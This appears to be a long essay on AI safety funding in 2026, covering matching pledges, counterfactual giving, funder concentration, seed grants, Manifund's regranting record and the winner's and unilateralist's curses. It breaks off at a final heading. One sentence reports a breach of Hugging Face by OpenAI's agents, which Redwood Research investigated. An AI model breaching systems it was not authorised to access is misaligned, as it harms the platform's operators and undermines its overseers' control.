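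A donor deciding whether to give to a matched group can't be sure the gift will unlock any matching money, because other people might have claimed the whole pledge anyway. For a project worth 3 with a one-to-one match and a 25% chance that part of the pledge would otherwise go unclaimed, a small gift is worth about 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5, well below the 6 implied by a matching appeal.

A match means even less when the same person funds both the match and the donation being matched. SFF's rules exclude donations that come directly or indirectly from a round's own funders. Because Moskovitz now helps fund SFF's grants, this rule would presumably exclude money from Coefficient.

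Lightcone Commons, which runs a process similar to SFF's, dropped the special treatment of matching pledges. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), founder Oliver Habryka asked evaluators to treat a match like any other evidence about a grant's cost-effectiveness. One reader who had received a matching pledge from SFF welcomed the change because much of the matching "isn't really counterfactual".

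### A conditional $10 million

Jaan Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on the condition that other funders gave an equal sum. Until they had given that much, another dollar from one of them could help release all of his money, but any dollar after that released no more of it.

The tentative list in Habryka's post had about $14.3 million from others: $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $3 million and $2 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and $300,000 from two individuals. Without Moskovitz, the total would have been about $9.3 million, just short of the $10 million threshold. No other funder could have brought the total below the threshold by dropping out alone. On these rough figures, someone who joined after the list appeared would not have unlocked Tallinn's money.

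Even Moskovitz's credit depends on what would have happened without him. Habryka might have found the $700,000 elsewhere, or Tallinn might have relaxed his condition. And if Tallinn had withheld the $10 million, he would probably have given much of it to similar projects through SFF, so the benefit of unlocking it is the difference between what the two processes would have funded.

When two funders in a Lightcone Commons round want to pay for the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $4 million, another has $1 million, and both want to give a group $500,000. The larger funder pays $400,000 and the smaller one pays $100,000. Without the smaller funder, the larger would have paid the full amount, so the smaller funder's grant displaces $100,000 of the larger funder's money, which moves to the next project on the larger funder's list.

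The rule reduces the incentive to wait for someone else to pay, but a funder could still leave a shared favourite off its list in the hope that others would cover it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, concedes that people can game the system somewhat but thinks others would notice. The software also simulates who would pay for what, so funders can see the effect of their money before they commit it. This gives a small funder much better information about d than a public grants database does.

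Tallinn's grants already worked this way in 2023, when he was the largest funder of both the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and a faster programme, Lightspeed Grants. SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions and took them into account so that groups that had applied to both wouldn't get too much (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). It also subtracted its own early grants from its later ones. The forecasting group AI Impacts received $72,000 early and SFF later recommended $179,000, so the early grant only gave it money sooner. The Topos Institute received $70,000 early and SFF later recommended only $4,000, so $66,000 of the early grant was additional.

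Donors outside a round can avoid some displacement by waiting until it ends. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what its evaluators would have funded if Tallinn had provided more money. He had already fixed his grants, so a gift to a group on the list couldn't reduce them. It could still reduce what SFF or Coefficient gives the group the following year.

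### New money and moved money

The field gains most when money comes from outside it. The LTFF's roughly $2 million for Lightcone Commons added no new money, because donors had already given it to a fund for this kind of work, which was closing. The only possible gain is that it went to better projects than it otherwise would have. Manifund reports that in September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. His commitment is more promising, because much of that money might otherwise have stayed invested or gone to other causes.

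Moskovitz's $29 million for the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is harder to classify. When SFF opened applications, it named Tallinn as the only funder. The Future of Life Institute had joined Tallinn as a funder in 2023, but SFF had never had a second funder on this scale. Tallinn gave about as much as the year before, so there is no sign that he cut his total because Moskovitz had joined. He might have given more without Moskovitz, though, and where the two supported the same group, each may have freed some of the other's money.

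The $29 million comes from the fortune that pays for most of Coefficient's work, but it seems unlikely to have reduced Coefficient's 2026 budget, which would only have exchanged one set of grantmakers for another. Coefficient was on course to more than double its AI giving that year, and staff time limited it more than money did. SFF's part-time evaluators could fund grants that Coefficient's staff had no time to investigate, so most of the $29 million would probably otherwise have been granted in later years. Spending that money now gives up the good it would have done later, which will be small if far more money has arrived by then.

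## Which good projects large funders leave unfunded

A project that no large funder would support may be weak. But large funders also pass over good projects because checking them takes too long, the law forbids the grant, or the funder's name or money would harm the grantee. Growth in funding affects each of these causes differently.

### Small grants and the cost of checking them

A funder has to read the proposal, call references and do the paperwork whether the applicant wants $20,000 or $2 million. Suppose this takes five staff days either way, at $1,500 a day. The $7,500 total is 0.4% of the larger grant but 38% of the smaller one.

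When staff time is scarce, a small grant has to do even more good per dollar to be worth the time. If the $2 million grant does 1.2 times as much good per dollar as a grant that just meets the funder's bar, the $20,000 grant must do 21 times as much to be an equally good use of five staff days. If checking the smaller grant took only half a day, it would need to do only 3 times as much.

Many small projects never reach a large funder. Of the five funders that Manifund expects to give the most in 2026, only Coefficient Giving had open calls for AI safety proposals at the start of November. Longview had no open call, Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply.

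The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does take applications, but its evaluators have little time for each. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by an evaluator in that year's main round, describes a request to glance at 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or about 20 seconds each. Evaluators also had to form opinions on at least 50 applications, and SFF had told them to expect 30 hours of work, which would allow at most 36 minutes for each. This evaluator spent much longer and still probably read no application in full. Someone from SFF's side replied that evaluators divided the closer investigations among themselves. In 2024 and 2025, Zvi also worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant.

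BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, built its grant programmes around quick checks. Its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000, the form takes about 15 minutes, and applicants wait five days on average. By November 1, 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. All but 27 date from 2026, so it approved nearly six per working day that year. Some went to biosecurity, and the count doesn't measure how many achieved anything. But the programmes show that a funder can make many small grants if it accepts less scrutiny of each one.

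Coefficient can also fund small grants without assessing them itself. In September 2026 it transferred its programme for people moving into the field to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Coefficient's staff then have one large grant to assess instead of many small ones.

### Legal limits on political money

In the 2025–26 election cycle, US law let an individual give a candidate for Congress $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election. The cap applies no matter how rich the donor is, so a candidate who wants to raise $1 million this way needs at least 143 donors. Charitable foundations can't give to candidates at all, and a rich donor can't legally reimburse other people for their contributions. These rules support Scott Alexander's point that some candidates need small donors.

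Rich donors can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which run their own advertising but may not coordinate it with a candidate. This only partly substitutes for giving to the candidate, who can't decide how a super PAC spends its money. Broadcasters can also charge super PACs more than they charge candidates, who are entitled to a broadcaster's lowest advertising rates in the weeks before an election.

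Different limits apply to lobbying by 501(c)(3) organisations, the charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts. Under a formula that most of them can choose, a charity may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a declining share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. The limit stops rising once the budget reaches $17 million.

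Another type of nonprofit, the 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, a $1,000 gift costs $650 after tax if it goes to a charity and $1,000 if it goes to a 501(c)(4), which is 54% more. For a donor who saves 10 cents per dollar, the difference is 11%. People with low tax rates therefore give up less when they fund this work, although a rich donor can still fund it without the deduction.

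### Groups that turn down some donors' money

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. METR says it has taken no funding from the companies either, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Its costs rise with the industry's pay because it has to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says it needs such people to assess increasingly complex arguments about whether the companies' models are safe.

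Much of the new money for AI safety could come from people whose donations METR has to refuse. METR may still benefit indirectly. If Anthropic employees pay for a training programme that a foundation used to support, the foundation can give the money it saves to METR. But an agreement to swap donations in this way would defeat the purpose of METR's rule against accepting their money.

Redwood Research's work illustrates the conflict that such rules try to prevent. Redwood investigated the breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Coefficient funds Redwood and that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on two AI companies going public. If an investigator's donors owned shares in the company under investigation, critics could reasonably doubt the findings, even if no donor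 had tried to influence them.

Research groups differ in which financial ties to AI companies they accept. According to Epoch AI's *support us* page, most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it also has paid or contractual relationships with large AI companies such as Google. The funder Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient, another funder, says that it will by default donate its equity in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies affected by the policy work it funds.

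Policy groups may also need donors from a particular country or political side. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that right-of-centre groups benefit from visibly right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. Coefficient can't meet either need by making larger grants. The shortage of European funders has begun to ease, since Astralis supports EU policy work with money from donors in several countries, and Jan Beckers has opened his fund in Germany. Manifund's list of funders includes no comparable newcomer on the American right.

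### What funders prefer not to support

Coefficient's staff sometimes find projects outstanding that Good Ventures then declines to support. The 2025 article gave some conservative groups as an example and noted that the limits on what Good Ventures would support had shifted over time. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz acknowledged on the Effective Altruism Forum that many of its staff disagreed with him. He added that he couldn't control the community's norms, but could control "whether I fuel it". Good Ventures may therefore turn down a project that staff think well of because he doesn't want to support certain people or behaviour.

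He also gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons, so his money could still reach such projects despite his preferences. But Lightcone Commons lets each funder choose which evaluators to follow, so he won't necessarily support everything its evaluators recommend.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had its own dispute in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF's rounds, can refuse to process a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefits. SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how SFC asked outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Nine organisations took part, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. SFC first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, but later said this was a mistake and the opinions were only advice.

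In September SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said SFC had not processed some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. SFC's stated concerns include work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. *SFF is very suboptimal* also describes eligibility rules meant to stop "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money.

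Some of these refusals may have been right. Groups in the same field are well placed to see how a project could backfire, though they may also compete with the applicant for money. SFC keeps each organisation's answers confidential, so applicants can't find out who objected. A lack of money doesn't explain the refusals, since the grants recommended in that round totalled far more than SFF had planned.

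### When a few funders share the same judgement

Large funders can also misjudge a project, and this matters more when few of them make the decisions. Suppose a funder fails to recognise 40% of good projects. If a second funder also misses 40%, but its mistakes are independent of the first's, only 16% of good projects go unrecognised by both. If instead 20% of good projects look bad to both funders, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest, each funder still misses 40% in total, but 25% go unrecognised by both. If their judgements are identical, both miss the same 40%.

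In 2026 an adviser to major donors argued that two funders of Coefficient's current size would be better than one twice as large. When one funder dominates, a grantee's survival may depend on one programme officer's opinion, and some groups plan their work around what Coefficient will think. A second large funder could decide close cases differently and step in if the first lost its money or reputation. It could also specialise, since a team used to making $100 million grants is rarely suited to making $100,000 grants. The adviser runs a fund and would benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

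The adviser also doubted that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year, so some of the new money would go unspent for a while if Coefficient received all of it. Coefficient was already on track to about double its total giving in 2026.

There is also a good case for concentrating funding. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation may hire them away from Coefficient and add little capacity. If it hires people with the same background and opinions, it won't correct many of Coefficient's mistakes either. Two organisations also need two sets of managers and lawyers, and they may both fund the same group unless they share their plans.

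The most serious objection to adding independent funders is that harmful projects become more likely to get money, because a project needs only one funder to go ahead. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a given harmful project, the project has nearly a 10% chance of being funded when there are two funders and a 40% chance when there are ten. Funders can reduce this risk by discussing doubtful projects before they decide, but if they always defer to each other, they lose the independence that made a second funder useful.

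This risk is a reason to have a handful of large funders, but hardly a reason to have only one. A single funder can also back something harmful, and nobody outside it has the same standing to object. How much a second funder adds depends on who makes its decisions, and AI safety institutions share many people. Lowe Lundin heads the new Transformative AI Fund, evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons and used to run Astralis's AI grants. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, advises its successor and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. Counting funders therefore overstates the number of independent judgements. New funders would probably add more if some of them hired people with experience in other areas, such as political advocacy or conventional philanthropy.

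### Coefficient's estimate for outside donors

In October 2025, Coefficient estimated that outside donors could find options 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. It gave four reasons for the estimate but no calculation or list of projects.

Two of the reasons, the projects that Good Ventures declines and the grantees that need a wider range of donors, support the estimate directly.

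The third reason was that other funders can find projects that Coefficient Giving overlooks. Coefficient admitted that it had been slow to see the rising value of technical safety work, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of it earlier. But this reason can't explain why the options Coefficient recommends are better, because Coefficient can't recommend a project it has overlooked.

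The fourth reason was that the whole field lacked money. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change as to AI safety. But a shortage would also make Good Ventures' own marginal grants unusually valuable, so it doesn't explain why an outside donor would do 2 to 5 times better.

Coefficient had a reason to sound optimistic because it was recruiting donors who could give at least $250,000 a year, but it also knows its rejected proposals better than outsiders do. The article still gives the October 2025 figure, which predates the near-tripling of Coefficient's own AI giving in 2026.

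More funding could move the ratio in either direction. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant did 1 unit of good per dollar in 2025 and the outside option did 3. If the marginal grant now does 0.5 and the outside option still does 3, the ratio has doubled to 6, but the outside donor's dollar does no more good than before. If other funders have since taken the best outside options and the next one does only 1, the ratio has fallen to 2 and the donor's dollar does a third as much good. Either is possible because giving by funders other than Coefficient has also grown severalfold. Donors should ask what a particular project would do with their money now, rather than rely on the old multiple.

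### How quickly gaps open and close

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, while other programmes for small grants were growing. Anyone could apply to it without an introduction. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth almost $35 million. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, then about $1.2 million in 2025.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) still had about $3.7 million, so lack of money was not why it closed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's departing head explains that other funders had started large programmes for similar grants and that the managers had found other work they considered more valuable. The head also doubted that full-time grantmakers stay close enough to research and to running organisations to understand them deeply.

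Legal and reputational concerns were another reason good projects went unfunded. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that faced extra legal risk when it paid individuals, companies or groups working close to policy. Most grants caused no trouble, but many of the ones the fund's head was most excited about took a disproportionate amount of time, so the head gradually began to consider only grants the charity could comfortably handle.

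The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund at the same charity, with about $0.9 million of the old fund's money and one full-time grantmaker. It accepts applications at any time and typically gives less than $150,000. The charity is working to reduce the legal friction. By November 1, the new fund had not published any grants. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, treats the fund as unproven in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It won't rely on its earlier evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund because the team and scope have changed.

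Lightcone Commons has dealt with some of the same friction through a different legal arrangement, which lets funders pay individuals, companies, 501(c)(4) groups and organisations outside the United States. It also imported most of the Long-Term Future Fund's open applications, so many of those applicants got another chance without reapplying.

In 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund was making far fewer small grants than before, which left a gap. Within a year, BlueDot was making many times more small grants than the fund ever had. BlueDot also offers new projects up to $200,000, and Coefficient's funding for founders starts at that amount, so nearly every size of early grant now has a programme. A new organisation may still go unfunded if neither BlueDot nor Coefficient likes its idea.

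### Which gaps more money can close

Extra funding can close most of the gap in small grants if some of it pays people to check proposals quickly. It can also pay for a legal structure that allows unusual grants, as Lightcone Commons does. Closing the gap in European policy funding requires donors with the right background, and some have already appeared.

A political candidate can receive at most $7,000 from each donor, even a founder worth billions, so the number of donors matters more than their wealth. Five hundred newly rich employees of AI companies could together give a candidate $3.5 million. None of them could give to METR while working at a leading AI company, even if METR needed the money.

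A larger budget doesn't correct a funder's mistakes. If Coefficient misjudges a good project, the project needs another donor who disagrees. That donor could be a small one who is able to judge the project well. Funders also refuse some projects because they fear harm. More money can make it easier for these projects to find a willing donor, but they should stay unfunded if the fears are justified.

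## Small donors backing unusual projects: payoff, record and errors

The argument that small donors should back unusual projects rests on four claims. Large funders already pay for the obvious projects. Small donors know people those funders have never met. A seed grant, which is early money for a person or project without a track record, shows whether the work deserves more. Large funders then pay to expand the projects that succeed.

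Benjamin Todd set out most of this in 2021 in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*. He described "angel" donors, named after the private investors who back start-ups before anyone else will, and suggested that people giving $100,000 to $2 million a year choose one area and spend a day or two a month on research. In May 2026, someone who works on AI safety communications and policy published a bolder version. The author expected new large funders to choose at first from existing organisations, so that donors who start organisations now will shape what grows later. The author also claimed that such donors could have orders of magnitude more impact than large grantmakers, but gave no calculation and had low confidence about magnitudes.

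The four claims don't all apply to the same projects. Good early results can change the mind of a large funder that ignored a researcher because a $20,000 grant wasn't worth its staff's time, but they may make no difference to one that refused a campaign for political or reputational reasons. A donor who backs such a campaign can't count on anyone to scale it, so the gift has to be worthwhile for what it buys directly.

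### Comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than someone else would, even if they are worse at the task. A grantmaker at a large funder with one free week might have to choose between checking a $5 million grant that does 1.5 units of good per dollar and checking five $50,000 seed grants that do 3 units per dollar. If a dollar at the funder's bar does 1 unit, the large grant adds 2.5 million units over the bar and the seed grants add 500,000 in total, so the grantmaker should check the large grant.

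A small donor spends the same week looking for seed projects and finds two, each costing $50,000 and worth 1.6 units per dollar. Together they add 60,000 units above the bar. The donor is a worse judge than the grantmaker, but the grantmaker is busy, so the field benefits from the donor's effort.

That conclusion depends on the figure of 1.6. If the donor's choices were worth only 0.8, the donor would still have the comparative advantage, because the grantmaker's time would still be worth more elsewhere. But the donor would do more good by adding to an existing grant at the bar, which a small donor can usually do without any research. Comparative advantage is a reason for the donor, rather than the grantmaker, to look for seed projects, but looking is worthwhile only if the donor's choices beat the bar.

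Sometimes a small donor is the better judge, usually because they know something about a person that no application would contain. Todd's examples include helping a trusted acquaintance to change career, go to graduate school or try out a new nonprofit. *Regranting in 2026* describes a case from Manifund's regranting programme, which gives budgets to individuals who choose grants on their own judgement. In October 2023 Joel Becker learned that Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, had research ready to start but wasn't sure whether to ask anyone for money. Becker gave him $7,200 to work on it for five weeks that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised over $2 million.

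*Regranting in 2026* also claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, since it compares one person's best ideas with another's marginal ones. But it only supports giving many people small budgets, because someone who knows of two excellent projects has no such advantage when choosing a tenth.

### What a seed grant is worth

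Suppose a $50,000 seed grant goes to a new group with a 5% chance of growing into one that can use $5 million at 1.5 times the bar. Spent elsewhere at the bar, the $5 million would do 5 million units of good. A successful group would do 7.5 million units with the same money, a gain of 2.5 million. The expected gain is 5% of that, which is 125,000 units, or 2.5 per dollar of the seed grant.

If there is a 60% chance that someone else would have seeded the group anyway, the expected gain falls to 50,000 units, or 1.0 per dollar, which is no better than the bar. But in that case the donor's grant frees the other person's money. If that person would spend it on grants that just meet the bar, the expected gain rises by 0.6 per dollar, to 1.6, but it stays at 1.0 if they would leave the money in the bank.

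The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. It leaves out freed money and whatever the first $50,000 achieves directly.

| Chance the group succeeds | Chance nobody else would have seeded it | Value of a dollar at the bar | Value per dollar of the seed grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 40% | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 40% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
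| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A donor reading a proposal can't reliably tell a 1% chance of success from a 5% one, and that difference alone changes the expected payoff fivefold.

The last two rows show the effect of growth in funding. If the bar halves and the group stays as good, moving $5 million into it gains twice as much, because the money would otherwise have gone to weaker projects. The seed grant is then worth four times the bar. This is a good reason to start new groups when money is plentiful, but plentiful money also pays for more people to look for groups to seed. If the chance that nobody else would have seeded the group drops from 40% to 10%, the grant is again worth no more than the bar.

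That chance has probably dropped a lot in 2026. BlueDot now funds many new projects, and Manifund lists several other sources of early money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets around 40 people approve quick grants from a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million at the programme's start. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start safety organisations, gives new nonprofits up to $3 million. Manifund's own Falcon Fund makes grants of mostly $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. A competent founder who applies to all of these will often get money from one of them. If they all refuse, that is some evidence against the project.

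The chance is higher for people who haven't applied anywhere. Long was one of them, so Becker's $7,200 grant probably made more difference to him than it would have to someone with five applications pending.

Several people have proposed that large funders repay the early donors of projects they later support. In a comment on Manifund's post *When you donate can matter more than where*, one reader gave the example of a small funder who gives $50,000 and gets it back when Coefficient Giving grants $500,000. This would discourage funders from waiting for each other, and Manifund considers such waiting a common problem. It would do little for long shots, though, because it repays only the original gift. A donor whose projects have a 5% chance of getting a large grant would recover only 5% of their money on average, while one who picked projects with an 80% chance would recover 80%.

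### The record of early grants

Manifund's regranting programme has the best public record of early AI safety grants, because it publishes each grant and often the regrantor's reasons. The table lists the successes that *Regranting in 2026* highlights.

| Recipient | Regrants | Other support at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside AI models during training | $143,000 | None | Merged into Resolution |
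| Robert Long | $7,200 | Not stated | Founded Eleos AI |
| Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying the inside of AI models | $2,500 | None | DeepMind and Anthropic use its tools |
| Joseph Bloom, independent researcher | $25,000 | Not stated | Leads model transparency work at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models | $190,000 | Not stated | Became a standard test in its subfield |
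| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 | No outside funding | Five full-time staff, with Coefficient among its funders |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | $335,000 | $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF | Grew from eight people to about 40 |

Apollo is weak evidence for the argument. Two large funders had already backed it, and Manifund concedes that this makes the grant less exciting than some of the others. Manifund still estimates a tenfold return, but that estimate depends on its guess that Apollo's company raised about $20 million in 2026.

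ChinaTalk fits better. It had been running part-time on $35,000 a year, and Becker thought philanthropists were avoiding China partly for political reasons and partly because they lacked expertise.

Timaeus is the most important example because Manifund uses it to justify the whole programme. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the group like a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. On this basis, the regrantors' $143,000 became $7.6 million, more than the entire programme's budget of $5.2 million up to then.

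The 20% is a guess and may be too low, since four of the seven founders Resolution lists came from Timaeus. Other parts of the calculation are too generous. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on successful hiring and the group's computing needs. Counting only the other $108 million, the return is 36-fold and the regrants are worth about $5.15 million, just under the programme's budget. Manifund also ignores dilution, which shrinks early investors' shares as later ones buy in. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself each year, the original 53-fold return would have been about 27-fold.

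A more serious problem with the start-up comparison is that investors pay for expected profits, so the price they pay is evidence of a company's value, whereas Coefficient's grant is a cost, and the money could have paid for something else. If Resolution does 1.5 units of good per dollar, as in the seed example, Timaeus's $32 million share adds 16 million units over the bar. For the regrants to match what $5.2 million would have done at the bar, there must have been about a one-in-three chance that Timaeus would never have got this far without them. If only the firm part of Resolution's grant is counted, the chance must have been nearly one in two.

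Manifund's own staff have doubted that the payoff was so high. Jesse Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, thought the regrants let Timaeus start several months sooner, but that it would probably have got its later funding anyway. Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, agreed about the time saved but was "pretty sure" that early public support also helped him raise money from SFF and others. Starting a few months sooner may be worth a lot when AI is advancing quickly, but it is worth much less than all of Timaeus's work.

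The highlighted grants total about $741,000, or 14% of the programme's budget. Manifund chose them by asking an AI model to rank all its regrants and using six of the top eight entries. This is a reasonable way to find successes, but it creates survivorship bias, because readers hear about the groups that survived and little about the rest. Even a programme with poor average results would have some successes to report after three years.

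Manifund praised two of these groups before it knew how they would turn out. Its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023) named Apollo the grant of the month and listed Hoogland's project among the new grants. This is some evidence that the regrantors recognised promising groups early, although it doesn't show how many others they were equally excited about.

Richardson's review comes closest to an account of both good and bad grants. It names three favourites, Timaeus, ChinaTalk and a survey of AI safety research, which together received about $189,000. It also names three grants that fitted the programme poorly, which received $550,000:

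- $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential new AI benchmark. Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that the benchmark might help companies build more capable AI.
- $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a publication run by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. Donors who liked its work could have given to it directly.
- $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that Richardson feared was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could manage.

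Hendrycks disputed his grant's inclusion, and Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, stressed that a poor fit for the programme wasn't necessarily a bad grant. The regrantor who backed SaferAI pointed out that SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which is a good reason for a smaller donor to fund it. So even this review isn't a count of failures. It shows that experts who were free to choose their grants often gave large sums to groups that already had backers, and that the grants most like seed funding were a small part of the spending.

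JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023, and it has made over 150 grants with about one full-time employee. Coefficient Giving, a larger funder, has admitted that the fund was ahead of it in supporting technical safety research, which large funders rarely do. But the fund moves millions of dollars a year for several donors, so its success is better evidence for independent professional funds than for individuals. Outsiders also can't check its other choices, because Manifund's database itemises only 9% of the money it attributes to the fund.

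Manifund's regrantors aren't typical small donors either. Evan Hubinger, the main backer of Timaeus, had mentored Hoogland in a research programme and knew the field well. A software engineer with $50,000 to give and few contacts in AI safety shouldn't expect similar results.

Most of these success stories also rely on the money a project later raised as the measure of its success, but later funders may have followed the early ones. Manifund (2025) thinks that public comments by Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. If so, SFF's grant isn't independent confirmation that the two regrantors chose well. A fairer test would be to take every seed grant from a single year, including the forgotten ones, and have researchers judge what each project produced without knowing who had funded it.

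### Why unusual projects look better than they are

In a 2021 reply to Todd, a critic asked why a small donor should think a project is good if Open Philanthropy hasn't funded it, and why the project would need more money if Open Philanthropy has. Todd answered the second question by saying that small gifts do roughly as much good as a large funder's marginal grants. On the first, he said that a rejected project can still be worth funding. Open Philanthropy might, for instance, pass over an international vaccine programme because it expects to find much better options in later years. Projects that narrowly missed a funder's bar in 2024 may also meet it now.

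The critic still recommended that small donors fund individuals whose work they know, projects that would embarrass a foundation, and the donors' own independent work. The two sides therefore agreed about unusual projects and disagreed mainly about ordinary ones.

A manager of Effective Altruism Funds, the group that included the Long-Term Future Fund, was more sceptical. The manager knew of no grant the funds had rejected for being strange, said it was easy to find private donors for odd ideas that made sense, and thought more decision-makers would probably just lower standards. Another reader suspected that people with strange ideas weren't applying. The Long-Term Future Fund later retreated from legally awkward grants, which gives that suspicion some support.

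The critic's first question is still a good one because of the *winner's curse*. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item, and a donor who picks the most promising of many projects has the same problem. If 20 projects are all worth 0.5 per dollar and the donor's estimates are typically off by about 1 in either direction, the best-looking project will appear to be worth about 2.4, although it is no better than the others.

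The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average:

corrected value = average + reliability × (estimate − average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the donor's estimates that reflects real differences between projects. Suppose the typical unusual project is worth 0.5, the donor estimates that a favourite is worth 3, and the reliability is 0.3. The corrected value is 0.5 + 0.3 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.25. The project still beats the bar of 1, but by 0.25 instead of 2.

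If informed funders have already refused the project, the donor should start from the value of the average refused project instead. Todd warned that large grantmakers have already considered and rejected many of the organisations that say they need money. If the average refused project is worth 0.2, the corrected value is 0.2 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 1.04, which leaves almost nothing to gain. The donor should therefore find out why the funders refused. If they refused because the grant was too small to check, or because the grantee needed a different kind of donor, the refusal is weak evidence about the project's quality.

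A second opinion helps more than extra enthusiasm. If another equally skilled person also estimates 3, and their mistakes are unrelated to the donor's, averaging the two estimates raises the reliability from 0.3 to 0.46 and the corrected value from 1.25 to 1.65. Two friends who heard the same pitch add much less, because they are likely to make the same mistake. Four regrantors backed Timaeus, while each of the three poor fits in Richardson's review had only one.

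Knowing someone personally can make an estimate more or less reliable. One donor, writing in *What small weird thing do you fund?*, believed there were good unusual projects that only they could fund, but found them mixed with many bad ones. The donor admitted being "rarely particularly skilled in telling the difference", and perhaps worse when emotions were involved. Donors who have the same difficulty should use a lower reliability. At 0.2 or below, the favourite in the first example no longer beats the bar.

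### When one donor is enough to cause harm

A small donor who overrates a useless project wastes the gift. If the project is harmful, the mistake hurts other people. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the danger of having many independent decision-makers the *unilateralist's curse*. Because each of them can act alone, the one who most overrates an action decides for everyone.

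When more people could fund a risky project, each of them should be more convinced of its value before giving. Suppose a project would do 1 unit of harm per dollar, and each donor's estimate of its value is off by a random amount, typically about 1. A single donor who funds anything with a positive estimate has a 16% chance of funding it. With five such donors judging independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 58%. To bring that back to 16%, each of the five would have to require an estimated benefit of about 0.8 units per dollar.

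Epoch's benchmark illustrates the problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner alone approved the $200,000, and confidentiality kept outsiders from judging the proposal. Richardson thought such benchmarks could speed up AI development by giving companies better material to train on, but acknowledged that people disagree about whether that is harmful. This doesn't show whether Aschenbrenner or Richardson was right. But a donor considering such a proposal should ask people who are likely to object for their views, and take a refusal to fund it far more seriously if the reason was harm rather than cost.

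Most seed grants don't need that much caution. A $2,500 grant for a research tool can hardly harm anyone, and with grants like that it is useful for donors to disagree and act on their own. The risk is greatest with publicity campaigns, political work, and research that could help people build dangerous systems. These overlap with the projects that large funders avoid and that supporters of the small-donor argument most want individuals to fund. SFF sought outside opinions on such contested grants in 2026, and a person giving alone can do the same with a few emails.

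### Research time and the alternatives

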